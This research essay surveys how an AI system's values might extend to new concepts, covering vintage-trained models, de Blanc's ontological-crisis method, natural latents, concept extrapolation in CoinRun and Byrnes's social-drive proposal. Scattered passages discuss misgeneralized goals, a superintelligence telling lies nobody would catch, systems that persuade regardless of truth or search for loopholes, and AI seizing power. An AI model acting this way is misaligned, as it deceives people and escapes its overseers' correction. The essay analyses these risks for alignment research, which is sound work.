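*Discerning What Matters* (2025) reports a test with unpublished material. In a first experiment, which used published dilemmas, six models did as well as members of the public or better. The second used 12 stories adapted from an unpublished collection, with morally loaded language removed. This time, three of the six models did worse than the public at identifying what mattered morally. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, scoring 0.35 below the public on a scale that predicts which of two answers a judge will prefer:

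P(judge prefers the model's answer) = 1 / (1 + e^0.35) ≈ 0.41

A judge comparing the two answers would therefore choose the model's about 41% of the time, which is a modest deficit. Professional philosophers did no better than the public. Some models did worse when the cues were gone, which is worrying because the disease researcher would need to spot morally important details that nobody has pointed out. But these models are now old, and the second experiment used new stories as well as removing the cues, so either change could explain the drop. The stories were also about everyday relationships, and none of them needed a concept that was new to the models.

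### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can avoid the problem of familiar material by training a model only on text from before a certain date. Owain Evans proposes such models in *Vintage Large Language Models* and suggests testing whether one trained on text up to 1989 could reinvent the web or quantum computing. He also suggests using them to simulate conversations with people from the past, but he does not propose testing whether their values extend to things that came later.

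In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They tested whether it could learn to write programs in Python, which did not exist then, from examples in its prompt. It managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In its most interesting success, it turned a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter into one that decoded it, by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests that a model can apply an old idea, the inverse of an operation, in a setting that came later. They did not test whether the model's values extended in the same way.

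Other teams have built models with earlier cut-offs. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 historical events to check whether such models have learned about later events. These checks are necessary because old collections often contain later material. Talkie learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, although its training text was supposed to end in 1930.

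The nearest thing to a test of values is an experiment by Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*. They asked Talkie and GPT-5.5, a modern model, to judge 12 contested practices, including contraception, the death penalty and marriage between people of different races. The two models took opposite sides on ten of them. (The main aim was to see whether talking to Talkie would change how people viewed the past. The 121 people who talked to it lowered their opinion of the morals of a century ago much more than the 119 who talked to GPT-5.5.)

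The ten disagreements fit Pope's view that models get their values largely from their training data. But they do not show whether old values extend to new concepts, because people in 1930 already had opinions about these practices. Yakura and colleagues deliberately left out anything Talkie could not know. They recast a 1954 poll about a Supreme Court ruling from that year as a question about teaching children of different races in the same schools, and they dropped questions they could not recast in this way. That made sense for their purpose, but it excluded the questions that would test whether old values extend to new concepts.

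It is also uncertain how well Talkie represents the values of its period. Yakura and colleagues compared its verdicts on eight of the practices with the oldest available polls, and majority opinion matched the verdict on five. Random guessing would match at least five 36% of the time. The polls were taken after 1930, so some of the mismatches may reflect changes in public opinion.

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues aim to build algorithms that learn from history how human morality progresses. These algorithms could help an AI system anticipate changes in people's views on old questions such as slavery. It is less clear that they would help with a distinction nobody had drawn before.

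### The test that is missing

No published study appears to have asked a model with an early training cut-off to judge things that came later, and compared its answers with what people thought when they first encountered them. Researchers could now run such a test by choosing concepts that appeared after the cut-off but can be described in older words, and asking the model about them without morally loaded terms.

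Brain death would be a good choice for Talkie. Hospitals began using the iron lung, an early breathing machine, in the late 1920s, so a reader in 1930 could understand a question about a man whose brain is beyond repair but whose heart still beats because a machine keeps him breathing. The researchers could ask whether a surgeon may take his heart to save someone else. Embryo models would be a worse choice, because the biologist J. B. S. Haldane had imagined growing babies outside the womb in 1924, and some science fiction had explored similar ideas by 1930.

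The right comparison is with the public's early reactions, not with today's opinions, since a model that disagreed with people today might be extending the values of 1930 correctly. Those values would also have changed somewhat by the time anyone asked about the new concept. The researchers could allow for this by including questions about old concepts from polls taken in the same years:

novelty gap = A(old) − A(new)

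Here A is the share of questions on which the model's usual verdict matches the majority's. If the model matched the public on 70% of questions about old concepts and 55% of those about new ones, the gap would be 15 percentage points. Some of this gap might be due to the newer questions being harder. Levine and colleagues have trained a model with the same design as Talkie on recent web text, and it could serve as a control. If the control's gap were 5 points, about 10 of Talkie's 15 points would be due to the concepts being new to Talkie.

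The test would need far more than 12 questions. Even with 200 questions of each kind, the gap for one model would have a standard error of up to 5 points. Researchers would also have to keep modern values out of the model. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge Talkie's answers while training it to hold conversations, and they acknowledge that this influenced Talkie's behaviour. They hope to use a model trained on old text as the judge instead.

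A large gap would support Byrnes only if the model had understood the questions. Talkie can barely write a line of Python, so it might misjudge the patient on the ventilator because it didn't understand his condition. The researchers could check this by first asking it factual questions, such as what would happen if someone switched off the ventilator. A small gap on concepts the model did understand would be good evidence for Millidge's view that judging a new outcome is the easy part.

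Researchers could run an easier test on current models by using invented concepts. They could make up a disease with two types, teach the distinction to a group of people and to a model, and see whether the model could predict how the people would choose between patients. But people tend to build imaginary things from familiar parts, so the model might succeed by recognising those parts.

Either test may have no single correct answer. People disagreed about brain death as soon as they had to think about it, and a model that confidently chose one side, even the majority's, would have misjudged what people wanted. Researchers should therefore ask the model to predict how much people would disagree, as well as which side would win. A system that could do this reliably could identify which discoveries it should bring to people before acting on them.

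## Translating values from an old world model into a new one

People have spent decades working out how the concept of death applies to patients on ventilators, and they still disagree. An AI system whose world model changes may not have that long, because it can't choose between actions until its goal applies to the new model. De Blanc, who described a temperature agent that could not locate its goal in quantum physics, proposed a way to translate a goal into a new model by calculation alone.

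### Matching the states of two models

The method works for small world models with a fixed list of possible states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a state with some probability, and the agent sees something that depends on that state. Programmers have given every state in the old model a number, U, for how good it is. The agent then comes to believe in a new model, whose states have no U values.

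De Blanc's solution is a map, φ (phi), from new states to old ones. It can match a new state to a single old state or divide it among several. The new state's value is the average value of the old states it matches, weighted by the map:

U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U(o)

Here s is a new state, o is an old one, and φ(o | s) is the share of s that the map assigns to o. Mathematicians write the result as U∘φ, which means "apply φ, then U".

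The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc wants the choice to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names the programmers gave the states. If the models have nearly the same structure, φ should come close to matching their states one to one. He expects the models to be similar because both describe the same reality.

To find such a map, he adds another, φ⁻¹, which runs from old states to new ones, and tests how well each model can simulate the other. For example, the agent can translate its present state into the old model, work out there what an action would do, and translate the result back. The maps are good if this detour gives nearly the same prediction as the new model does directly. De Blanc measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

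D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(s) × log₂(P(s) / Q(s))

P is the correct set of probabilities and Q is the approximation. The divergence is zero when the two agree. When P is certain of one outcome, it equals log₂(1/q), where q is the probability that Q gave to that outcome. De Blanc adds up these divergences over every starting state and chooses the maps that make the total as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(S₁ ‖ S₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(S₀ ‖ S₁φ⁻¹)

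The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving between states when the agent takes action x, and S holds the probabilities of what it will see in each state.

| Part of the total | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) | Errors when the old model predicts what actions do in the new one |
| D(S₁ ‖ S₀φ) | Errors when the old model predicts what the agent sees in new states |
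| Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) | Errors when the new model predicts what actions do in the old one |
| D(S₀ ‖ S₁φ⁻¹) | Errors when the new model predicts what the agent sees in old states |

(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two observation terms, which makes the matrices the wrong sizes to multiply. The version above follows his description in words.)

This total does not include the goal, U. De Blanc chooses the map entirely for its predictions, then applies it to the goal.

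### A corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations, labelled A to D from left to right. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at D. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations, 1 to 5. De Blanc thinks the agent should still stand at the right end. The only other answer he finds at all plausible is one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected.

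No map can match the two models perfectly, because the old corridor takes three steps to walk and the new one takes four. De Blanc looked for the best compromise by starting from random maps and repeatedly making small improvements. Different runs ended on different maps, so he kept the best result from ten runs.

| New location | Old location it matches | Value if the goal is D | Value if the goal is C |
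|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | B (0.503) or C (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | C | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | D | 1 | 0 |

With the goal at D, all the value goes to location 5, as de Blanc expected. This was an easy case because the agent can see when it is at the right end, so any map that matched location 5 to the middle of the old corridor would predict the wrong observation. Locations 2, 3 and 4 all look the same to the agent and differ only in where steps from them lead.

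Those steps fit badly at location 3. In the new model, a step right from there always leads to location 4. To predict this with the old model, the agent translates location 3 into B or C with about equal probability, steps right to C or D, and translates back. This gives location 4 a probability of only 36% and location 5 a probability of 50%. The divergence for this one prediction is log₂(1/0.36), or about 1.5 bits. Translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it at the two ends, as de Blanc remarks of states in general, but location 3 comes back as itself only 27.6% of the time and more often comes back as location 2 or 4.

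De Blanc considered only the goal at D, but his map also determines how a goal at C would be translated. Location 4 would be worth 1 and location 3 would be worth 0.496. The 0.496 is an average that arises because there were no predictive grounds for choosing between B and C. Nobody judged location 3 to be about half as good as location 4.

The programmers might have wanted the agent to stand one step from the right end, in which case location 4 is worth 1 and location 3 is worth nothing. Or they might have wanted it to stand two steps from the left end, in which case location 3 is worth 1 and location 4 is worth nothing. Both descriptions picked out C in the old corridor, so the programmers had no reason to decide which they meant, just as doctors before the ventilator had no reason to choose between definitions of death. The translated goal fits neither description, and this mismatch would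 affect what the agent did. If it were offered either location 3 for certain or a gamble with a 49% chance of location 4 and otherwise location 1, the agent would take location 3.

### Distinctions that the map ignores

Suppose φ matches two new states, s₁ and s₂, to the old states in the same proportions. The formula for U′ then gives the same answer for both, whatever the old goal was:

if φ(o | s₁) = φ(o | s₂) for every o, then U′(s₁) = U′(s₂)

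So the translated goal places no value on any distinction that φ ignores. If the disease researcher's old model has one state for a patient with the disease, and φ matches both new types to it, the translated goal will treat the types as equal.

A better map might separate the types by their effects, for example by matching the early type of multiple sclerosis to old states with more lesions. But like the expected-value calculation, it would derive the new type's value only from the values people had already given the old states, so it couldn't show that the type matters in itself.

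The same formula also limits how good or bad anything new can be. An average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so:

lowest old value ≤ U′(s) ≤ highest old value

If a system discovered a form of suffering worse than anything in its old model, the translated goal could not give that suffering a lower value than the worst state in the old model. In the corridor, location 3 always gets a value between those of locations 2 and 4, so no goal written for four locations can turn into the goal of standing only at location 3.

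Ignoring a new distinction is often the right thing to do. When chemists found that oxygen atoms come in different weights, nobody needed to decide whether some water was morally better. But de Blanc's method would treat the disease in the same way as the oxygen, and its output would not distinguish the two cases. The method does at least produce an explicit map, so a developer could list the new states that φ merges or splits, such as location 3, and show people the list. For any sizable world model, though, the list would be very long, and most of it would be as unimportant as the weights of oxygen atoms.

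### Objections to the method

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change or if the two models divide time differently. He wanted to get other people working on the problem.

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought that choosing a world model involves so many hard philosophical problems that looking for a specific algorithm was doomed, or at least highly premature. The corridor with its goal at C supports this view, because translating that goal requires knowing what the programmers meant, which more computing would not reveal.

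Another reader asked why de Blanc used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes if P and Q swap places. Part of the answer is that swapping them would make the divergence infinite whenever a translation gave any probability to something the correct model ruled out, as happens at location 3, so the measure could not rank imperfect maps. The total also treats the two models alike, because it includes errors in both directions. But de Blanc doesn't explain why this measure should decide what an agent wants, when others would also avoid infinities and might select a different map and hence different values.

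Translation may also fail in ways that are hard to see. Stuart Armstrong described several in a short typology from October 2011, which LessWrong lists on its *ontological crisis* page. If an AI's goal were completely scrambled, the AI might be unable to affect its score. Armstrong thought the most dangerous outcome was a new goal that resembled the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would struggle to notice the change.

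A commenter replied that the kind of AI Armstrong had in mind would never abandon its old world model. Such an AI starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possibility it will ever consider, and its programmers write the goal in the same terms. When evidence surprises the AI, it can only become more confused or explain the evidence in those terms. For example, an agent that considered only corridors with four locations might decide that the walk took longer than expected because its steps sometimes fail. Its goal would still apply, so it would face no crisis. But the goal might no longer correspond to anything the programmers wanted, and the agent would have no reason to stop and ask.

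De Blanc had suggested something similar for practical use. The agent would begin with many candidate models, and its programmers would translate the goal into all of them before turning the agent on. This could work for corridors of every length, but not for a corridor with a hidden door that none of the candidate models included. A machine-only concept is likely to be missing from the candidate models too, because the programmers can't list models built on concepts they don't have.

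Programmers could also give the agent preferences about how to extend its goal, such as a rule that similar states should have similar values. A LessWrong reader who proposed this gave the example of a robot that avoids gambling with one resource and later discovers another. The old goal does not determine how cautious to be with the new resource, and the reader added that no answer is right in advance. Someone would have to use judgement to choose the rules for extending values.

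### Natural latents

De Blanc takes two models as given and looks for the best map between them. It would be more reassuring to know beforehand that a concept will have a counterpart in any good model. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove conditions that guarantee such a counterpart in a limited class of cases.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain those parts differently. Each explanation uses a latent, which is a variable the agent infers rather than observes directly, such as the bias of a die. A latent, Λ (lambda), is natural if it meets two conditions.

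The condition of mediation is that Λ accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Once someone knows Λ, seeing one part tells them nothing more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The condition of redundancy is that either part alone is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Suppose a shop keeps the left shoe of each pair in one box and the right shoe in another. The shoes in a pair are always the same colour, but their scuffs are unrelated. Alice explains the match by colour. Anyone can learn the colour by opening either box, and someone who knows it can learn nothing more about one shoe from the other, so colour is a natural latent. Bob explains the match by the factory batch the pair came from. There are 12 batches, four in each of three colours. His explanation is as good as hers, and he can work out her concept from his own by looking up the colour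 of the batch. Alice can't work out the batch from the colour, because a brown shoe could have come from any of four batches.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. They assume that the two agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and that both latents satisfy mediation. Naturalness is sufficient because Bob's latent must capture everything X₁ and X₂ share, which includes Alice's latent. It is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, and Alice's has to be recoverable from each. If both agents' latents are natural, each agent can work out the other's.

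The conditions need only hold approximately. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does it again. The two batches usually give the same answer. After seeing one batch, she has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer from the other. The theorem limits how uncertain she can be about that answer if she knows only the bias:

0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

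Mediation is exact here, so its error is zero. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty. A small failure of the conditions therefore makes the translation only slightly worse.

This helps de Blanc's temperature agent. In a gas at equilibrium, any moderately large portion is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of separate portions are almost unrelated. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent. If the agent's quantum model still explains what the portions have in common, the agent has enough information to recover the temperature, even though the model contains no atoms of the old kind. It would still have to find the right calculation. Wentworth and Lorell accept that identifying which words refer to which latents is hard.

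Many concepts will not qualify, since natural latents do not always exist. For example, the heights of two sisters are related because the sisters have the same parents. The parents' genes help to explain the resemblance, but they fail the test of redundancy because nobody can work them out from one daughter's height.

The theorem also bears on machine-only concepts if the machine takes Alice's place and people take Bob's. If the machine's concept is natural, people predict the same observations equally well, and their own concepts account for what those observations have in common, then people could in principle work out the machine's concept from concepts they already have. A concept that was out of reach would have to break one of these conditions. Equal prediction is the condition most likely to fail, because a research system usually keeps a new concept when it helps predict something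 that people can't. In that case, the theorem guarantees nothing until people can predict equally well. Even if they then worked out what the concept is, they would still not know its value.

### Whether natural concepts stay natural

Wentworth has also proposed the broader natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that disputes it, describes it as the expectation that many kinds of mind will converge on the same compact summaries of the world because those summaries help with prediction. The theorem doesn't prove this, but Wentworth and Lorell cite some evidence for it. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list of things it could mean. Researchers also find human concepts inside neural networks, and different networks seem to develop similar internal representations.

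This evidence mostly concerns concepts that help with prediction. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* expects some overlap between AI and human concepts for the "purely predictive aspects of the natural world". That overlap would not guarantee that AI would share the concepts people use to decide what is good.

Byrnes raises a different difficulty in a footnote to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. To judge a new technology, a system has to evaluate a future world in which people already use it, and that world may have different natural abstractions from the present one. Byrnes put this to Wentworth in 2022, but says they talked past each other and did not resolve it.

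The ventilator is a good example. Before it existed, death came close to being a natural latent over the state of a person's heart and the state of their brain, because a doctor who knew one could infer the other. The ventilator broke the redundancy. Suppose that one in ten patients with a beating heart on a certain ward has no brain function. A doctor who knows only that a patient's heart is beating is then left with this much uncertainty about the brain:

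−0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

Before the ventilator, the figure was close to zero, and someone who tested the concept of death thoroughly in 1900 would have found that it worked well. The theorem held for that world, but it applies to one fixed set of probabilities, and the ventilator changed them.

An AI system doing research would create such inventions itself, so its developers would need concepts that stay clear in every future it might choose to bring about. Byrnes thinks searching for them is "not obviously doomed". But he adds that a concept would also have to be safe for a powerful system to pursue single-mindedly, and useful enough to help society withstand other, hostile AI systems. He knows of no concept that meets all these requirements.

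Wentworth and Lorell's result is still useful for a narrower job. A developer could use it to test whether a concept that is natural today would remain natural after a proposed invention, at least if the system can predict the invention's effects. The concept of death would fail this test if the proposed invention were the ventilator. People would then know that they had a decision to make about how to define death, though the test would not show them which definition to choose.

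### Simple concepts in a mistaken model

*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, May 2026) argues that some of the concepts developers most want an AI system to respect belong to a mistaken picture of the world. Byrnes's main example is manipulation. Most people want AI systems to advise them without manipulating them, but both advice and manipulation change what a person wants, and nobody has found a principled line between them.

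Byrnes thinks people use an intuition about free will to tell manipulation from other influence. They imagine a person's will as the uncaused source of the person's actions. If Bob lies about what a button does and someone presses it, the press seems to come from Bob's will, so people say that Bob manipulated the person. But every decision has earlier causes, including hunger, upbringing and conversations with friends. Byrnes argues that a system that models people well enough will represent them much as a programmer thinks of software, as something that responds predictably to whatever acts on it. The idea that some influences respect a person's will and others bypass it would then have nothing to refer to.

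De Blanc's method would not preserve the distinction between "advised" and "manipulated". The old model has a separate state for each, while the new one contains only a detailed causal history of the conversation. If both old states predict that history equally well, φ will divide it between them, and the conversation will get an intermediate value like that of location 3.

Temperature seems to be a counterexample, since an observer who could track every particle would not need it either. Byrnes considers this comparison when discussing Abram Demski's proposal that an agent is roughly something whose results are easier to predict than its actions. The definition may be sound, but it doesn't distinguish advice from manipulation. A person brainwashed into wanting paperclips might pursue them in ingenious, unpredictable ways and would still count as an agent.

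Other definitions also have problems. Max Harms would penalise any difference between what a person wants and what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, but he admits that this discourages good advice as well as bad. Another option is to build a system that doesn't care what people end up wanting, but changing what people believe usually changes what they want too. Byrnes wants AI systems to explain difficult truths, especially about AI safety, and he doubts that a system could do this well without caring whether its listeners understood.

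People get by with a mistaken intuitive model, and Byrnes asks whether an AI system could do the same. The moon seems to follow a person walking at night, but an engineer who sees it that way can still plot a course to the moon by using an accurate model at work. This worries Byrnes because the engineer plans without the intuitive model. An AI system might likewise keep a concept of manipulation while planning its conversations with a model in which that concept plays no role.

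Wentworth replied in the comments that a useful concept of non-manipulation probably does exist. He argued that a general intelligence solves large problems by dividing them into smaller ones. If the part working on one subproblem could overwrite the goals of the others, the system would never finish anything, so any capable mind must have some way to prevent this. Wentworth suspected that different minds would arrive at the same solution, but conceded that he couldn't say what it is. Byrnes answered that human minds don't have such separate parts, and that someone drying a sweater for a party keeps the party in mind throughout. Wentworth objected that people often do lose sight of the larger goal. Even if Wentworth is right about minds, a rule that stops parts of one system from interfering with each other might not match what people mean by manipulation.

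Another commenter defined deception without mentioning free will. Under this definition, one party tells another falsehoods or partial truths, and the listener forms false beliefs and acts on them in a way that serves the speaker. This covers Bob and the button. It helps less with an explanation of a new discovery, where someone has to judge which omissions are misleading. Byrnes agreed that a precise concept can capture much of what people meant by a similar but confused everyday one. He thinks it is pointless to argue about whether the precise concept is what they really meant, since that question has no answer. A developer would still have to choose a precise concept, and each choice would allow some conversations that another would forbid.

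## Extending values when no translation exists

In Byrnes's example of manipulation, a developer must choose between several precise concepts, and neither de Blanc's maps nor the theorem about natural latents can determine which one people would want. Other proposals would have an AI system ask people, help people judge, react to new things as a person would, or follow a process that people have agreed to trust, instead of calculating an answer from the old world model.

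### Noticing that a concept has come apart

Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when the world changes so much that old concepts no longer apply cleanly. His remedy is concept extrapolation, which Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, define as taking a concept or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general one. The system would first have to notice that its goal had splintered. It could check whether two simple versions of the goal, R₁ and R₂, agree on everything familiar and disagree on something new:

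R₁(s) = R₂(s) for every familiar situation s, but R₁(s) ≠ R₂(s) for some new s

Both versions have to be simple. Otherwise every goal would splinter constantly, because someone could always write a version that treats all patients alike except the one who arrives next Tuesday. Once the system has found two such versions, it can ask a person to choose between them, or act cautiously until someone does.

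Armstrong tested this on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that trained on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents often missed it and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards in training, so the agents had no way to learn which one was the goal.

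Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, first reproduced this failure. They then tried a proprietary algorithm from Armstrong's company, Aligned AI. Their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any rewards there. The algorithm compared what the agent saw with its training and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to going right and getting the coin. A cautious version of the agent pursued the average of the two goals. For another version, a human overseer compared two pictures, one typical of each goal, and picked the one with the coin. The agent then practised on the new levels, using the chosen goal as its reward. The researchers tested on 50,000 levels:

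| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, jumping at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Cautious, pursuing both goals | 65.42% |
| After one human answer | 71.70% |

An agent that only moves right picks up more than half the coins, so standard training added less than 4 percentage points to that baseline. The human answer raised the gain to about 16 points. The agent would now turn back for a coin it had passed, though it still missed the coin in 28% of levels.

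The cautious agent did fairly well because its two goals hardly conflict. It can collect the coin and then go right. Averaging would not help the disease researcher as much. Suppose one version of its goal counts a patient with the first type of the disease as two patients, and the other version does the same for the second type. A programme that helps ten thousand patients of either type then scores:

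½ × 20,000 + ½ × 10,000 = 15,000

The two programmes tie, and the system is back to tossing a coin.

The company also tested its method on photographs of faces. In the labelled photographs, smiling people always had the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling people always had "SAD". A program had to learn to sort the pictures in two ways, by expression and by word, using unlabelled photographs in which the two sometimes conflicted. When a tenth of the unlabelled photographs had such a conflict, the company's method was correct about 92.5% of the time. A program could reach 75% mostly by guessing.

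Both experiments involve new combinations of familiar features. The coin, the end of the level, the smiles and the words were all visible during training, and people had names for them. More varied training would have solved the problem in the game. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level learned to find coins anywhere. Developers could vary the coin's position only because they knew about coins, so this solution isn't available for a feature that nobody has discovered.

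With a machine-only concept, the system might still produce the rival versions of its goal. Asking people to choose between them is the step most likely to fail. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one goal from 1,024, but the person answering has to see how the candidates differ. In the game, a picture of each was enough, whereas a doctor looking at two patients with different types of the disease would see the same symptoms in both.

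Armstrong distinguishes cases in which people know what they want but haven't described it in enough detail from cases in which their preferences are undefined. Asking people what they want helps only in the first kind of case. A doctor who hesitates over the two types could be in either position, and the test for splintering gives the same result in both. The test could also raise far too many alarms, since a system that forms thousands of concepts will find many ways to split its goal. The test could ignore versions of the goal that aren't simple, but how simple a version looks depends on the concepts the system uses to write it down.

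### Helping people to judge

AI systems could help the doctor answer. A system might break a hard question into parts that a person can judge, and then combine the answers. Or two systems could debate the question while a person judges which one won, in the hope that false claims are harder to defend than to attack. Either way, the person would not have to master the whole subject.

They would still have to understand some of it. To use the parts, a judge has to understand each one and be able to tell that together they answer the original question. A judge of a debate has to recognise when an objection succeeds. Small mistakes also add up. If a conclusion depends on n parts, and the judge gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then:

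P(every part is right) = pⁿ

A judge who is right 99% of the time has an 82% chance of getting all of 20 parts right, but only a 37% chance of getting all of 100 parts right.

For the disease researcher, the parts might include how many patients each programme would help, how old they are and how much better they would feel. The doctor can judge all of these, and they are the same for both programmes. The doctor must still decide whether the difference between the two types matters in itself, which was the original question. In a debate, one system might compare the difference to that between sleep and coma, and the other to a difference in blood group. The doctor could learn a lot from hearing both, but would have to judge the new concept to decide which comparison fits, and no earlier judgement settles that.

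In 2026, Zhu and Lazar collected lists of moral considerations from leading models. The lists suggest that AI could at least keep judges from overlooking familiar points. AI may help less with a new concept, since the grandmasters in the 2025 chess study struggled even after seeing AlphaZero's moves.

It is hard to test whether such help improves judgements of value. The natural test is whether people with help reach an answer that researchers already know, but researchers have no such answer for a concept that no human has ever valued. They could check whether judges became more confident or agreed more, but misleading help could have the same effects.

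In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes argues that an AI system that wants people to be pleased with its answer will try to convince them, whether or not it is right. He points out that experts disagree about how to align AI, so some must already be convinced by plans that would not work. He also imagines an optimist who hopes debate would work if the systems were eager to please and had no wish to escape control. A pessimist replies that a system that wants people to feel helped doesn't necessarily want to win the debate, and a debate is only informative if both sides are trying to win.

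### Reactions like a person's

Byrnes's own plan is to give an AI system feelings similar to people's. He has argued that concepts seem to extend easily because people consult their feelings about each new case, so a system with similar feelings might extend them in a similar way. The plan is meant for a future kind of AI that learns as the human brain does, rather than for today's language models. Programmers would have to write its reward function, the code that determines what the system is rewarded for, and Byrnes would model it on human social instincts.

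Byrnes concentrates on two drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend is thinking about you. It makes people want to be liked, and it grows into pride in being honest or helpful even when nobody is watching. Byrnes thinks an AI system would need both. A powerful system with only sympathy might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, because that would make them feel good. Pride and respect for other people's wishes would discourage this. He would probably not give the AI the human enjoyment of an enemy's suffering.

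People are the best evidence for this plan. Byrnes reasons that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AI systems should be able to as well. But nobody has built such a system, and his account of how these drives work in the brain is a hypothesis. He also acknowledges that some people make the world worse, so developers would need to know why people turn out differently.

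Byrnes describes three ways the plan could fail. In one, the system has the wrong "moral circle", the set of beings it cares about. It might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or care so much about teddy bears that it gives them resources people need. He thinks human brains recognise other people by cues such as faces, voices and ways of walking. In less clear cases, such as a bee or a fly, whether someone sympathises depends partly on their culture and partly on which attitude feels better.

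Another danger is that good behaviour may depend on a balance of power. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could plan lies that nobody would discover, so it might have nothing to stop it from lying. Byrnes concludes that some people's pride in their honesty would survive extreme power, but only under the right conditions.

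The last danger is that the desire for good outcomes may slowly override the desire to behave well. A system that wanted people to feel pleasure, and also wanted to respect social norms, might gradually change the norms until drugging everyone became acceptable. Byrnes used to suspect this problem could not be solved even in principle. He now thinks a far-sighted system that valued its own good behaviour would notice what it was doing and object. But developers would have to balance the two drives correctly, and he doesn't know what the right balance is.

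The moral circle seems the part most likely to fail for a concept that no human has judged. The process in insects that has some properties of pain, for example, has no face or voice, so the system's sympathy would depend on the cues its developers had chosen, not on whether the insects were suffering. Byrnes leans towards making the system care about people specifically, and letting animals benefit to the extent that people want them to. People would then have to answer the question about insects themselves. In the disease example, if patients with both types feel equally ill, sympathy gives the system no reason to prefer either group.

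The plan also raises Byrnes's dilemma again about whether to keep adjusting a system's desires or to fix them in place. He finds both options unacceptable but notes that people would face the same dilemma without AI.

His preferred plan would postpone the problem. He would build a system that takes pride in discovering the truth and sharing it, even when people don't want to hear it. The system would think about new technologies and discuss them with people before anyone built them, so the world would change more slowly. He hates this plan and expects it to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse. He also warns that rigorous thinking could transform a system's world model even if nobody built anything.

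### How human-like safe motives must be

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI system can be safe even if its motives are quite unlike a person's. His essay is partly a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods will produce AI systems with alien motives and that these will lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith agrees that the motives may be alien, but he notes that language models learn what people mean by honesty and helpfulness early in training, which gives developers human concepts to build on. He accepts that if a system reshaped the whole future to fit a goal, a small error in the goal could destroy almost everything people value. But he thinks developers should aim for a system that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, which he expects to allow much more room for error.

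He illustrates this with two AI systems that avoid lying. One uses the human concept of honesty, and the other uses "schmonesty", a concept that matched honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The second system is still safe if the two concepts also match in the situations where it could do serious harm. Similarly, two honest people can disagree about strange hypothetical cases, and their friends still trust them both.

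Carlsmith thinks the risk depends on how a system uses its concept. A program with a slightly odd idea of a cat may still sort cat photographs reliably, but the oddness matters more if the program has to create the most cat-like image possible. Suppose that schmonesty wrongly permits one lie in a thousand. A system that chooses its actions for other reasons and only checks them against schmonesty will rarely come across that lie, but a system that searches all thousand for one it is allowed to tell will always find it.

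A safe system could end up searching this way by accident. If its rules block the easiest route to a difficult goal, it may look for the nearest route they don't block. Carlsmith considers this one of the biggest problems for his approach. He notes that an ontological crisis could cause it if the system's definition of lying no longer applied. He still thinks relying on alien systems smarter than people to refuse power would be extremely dangerous, and if it were necessary, he would want to stop as soon as possible.

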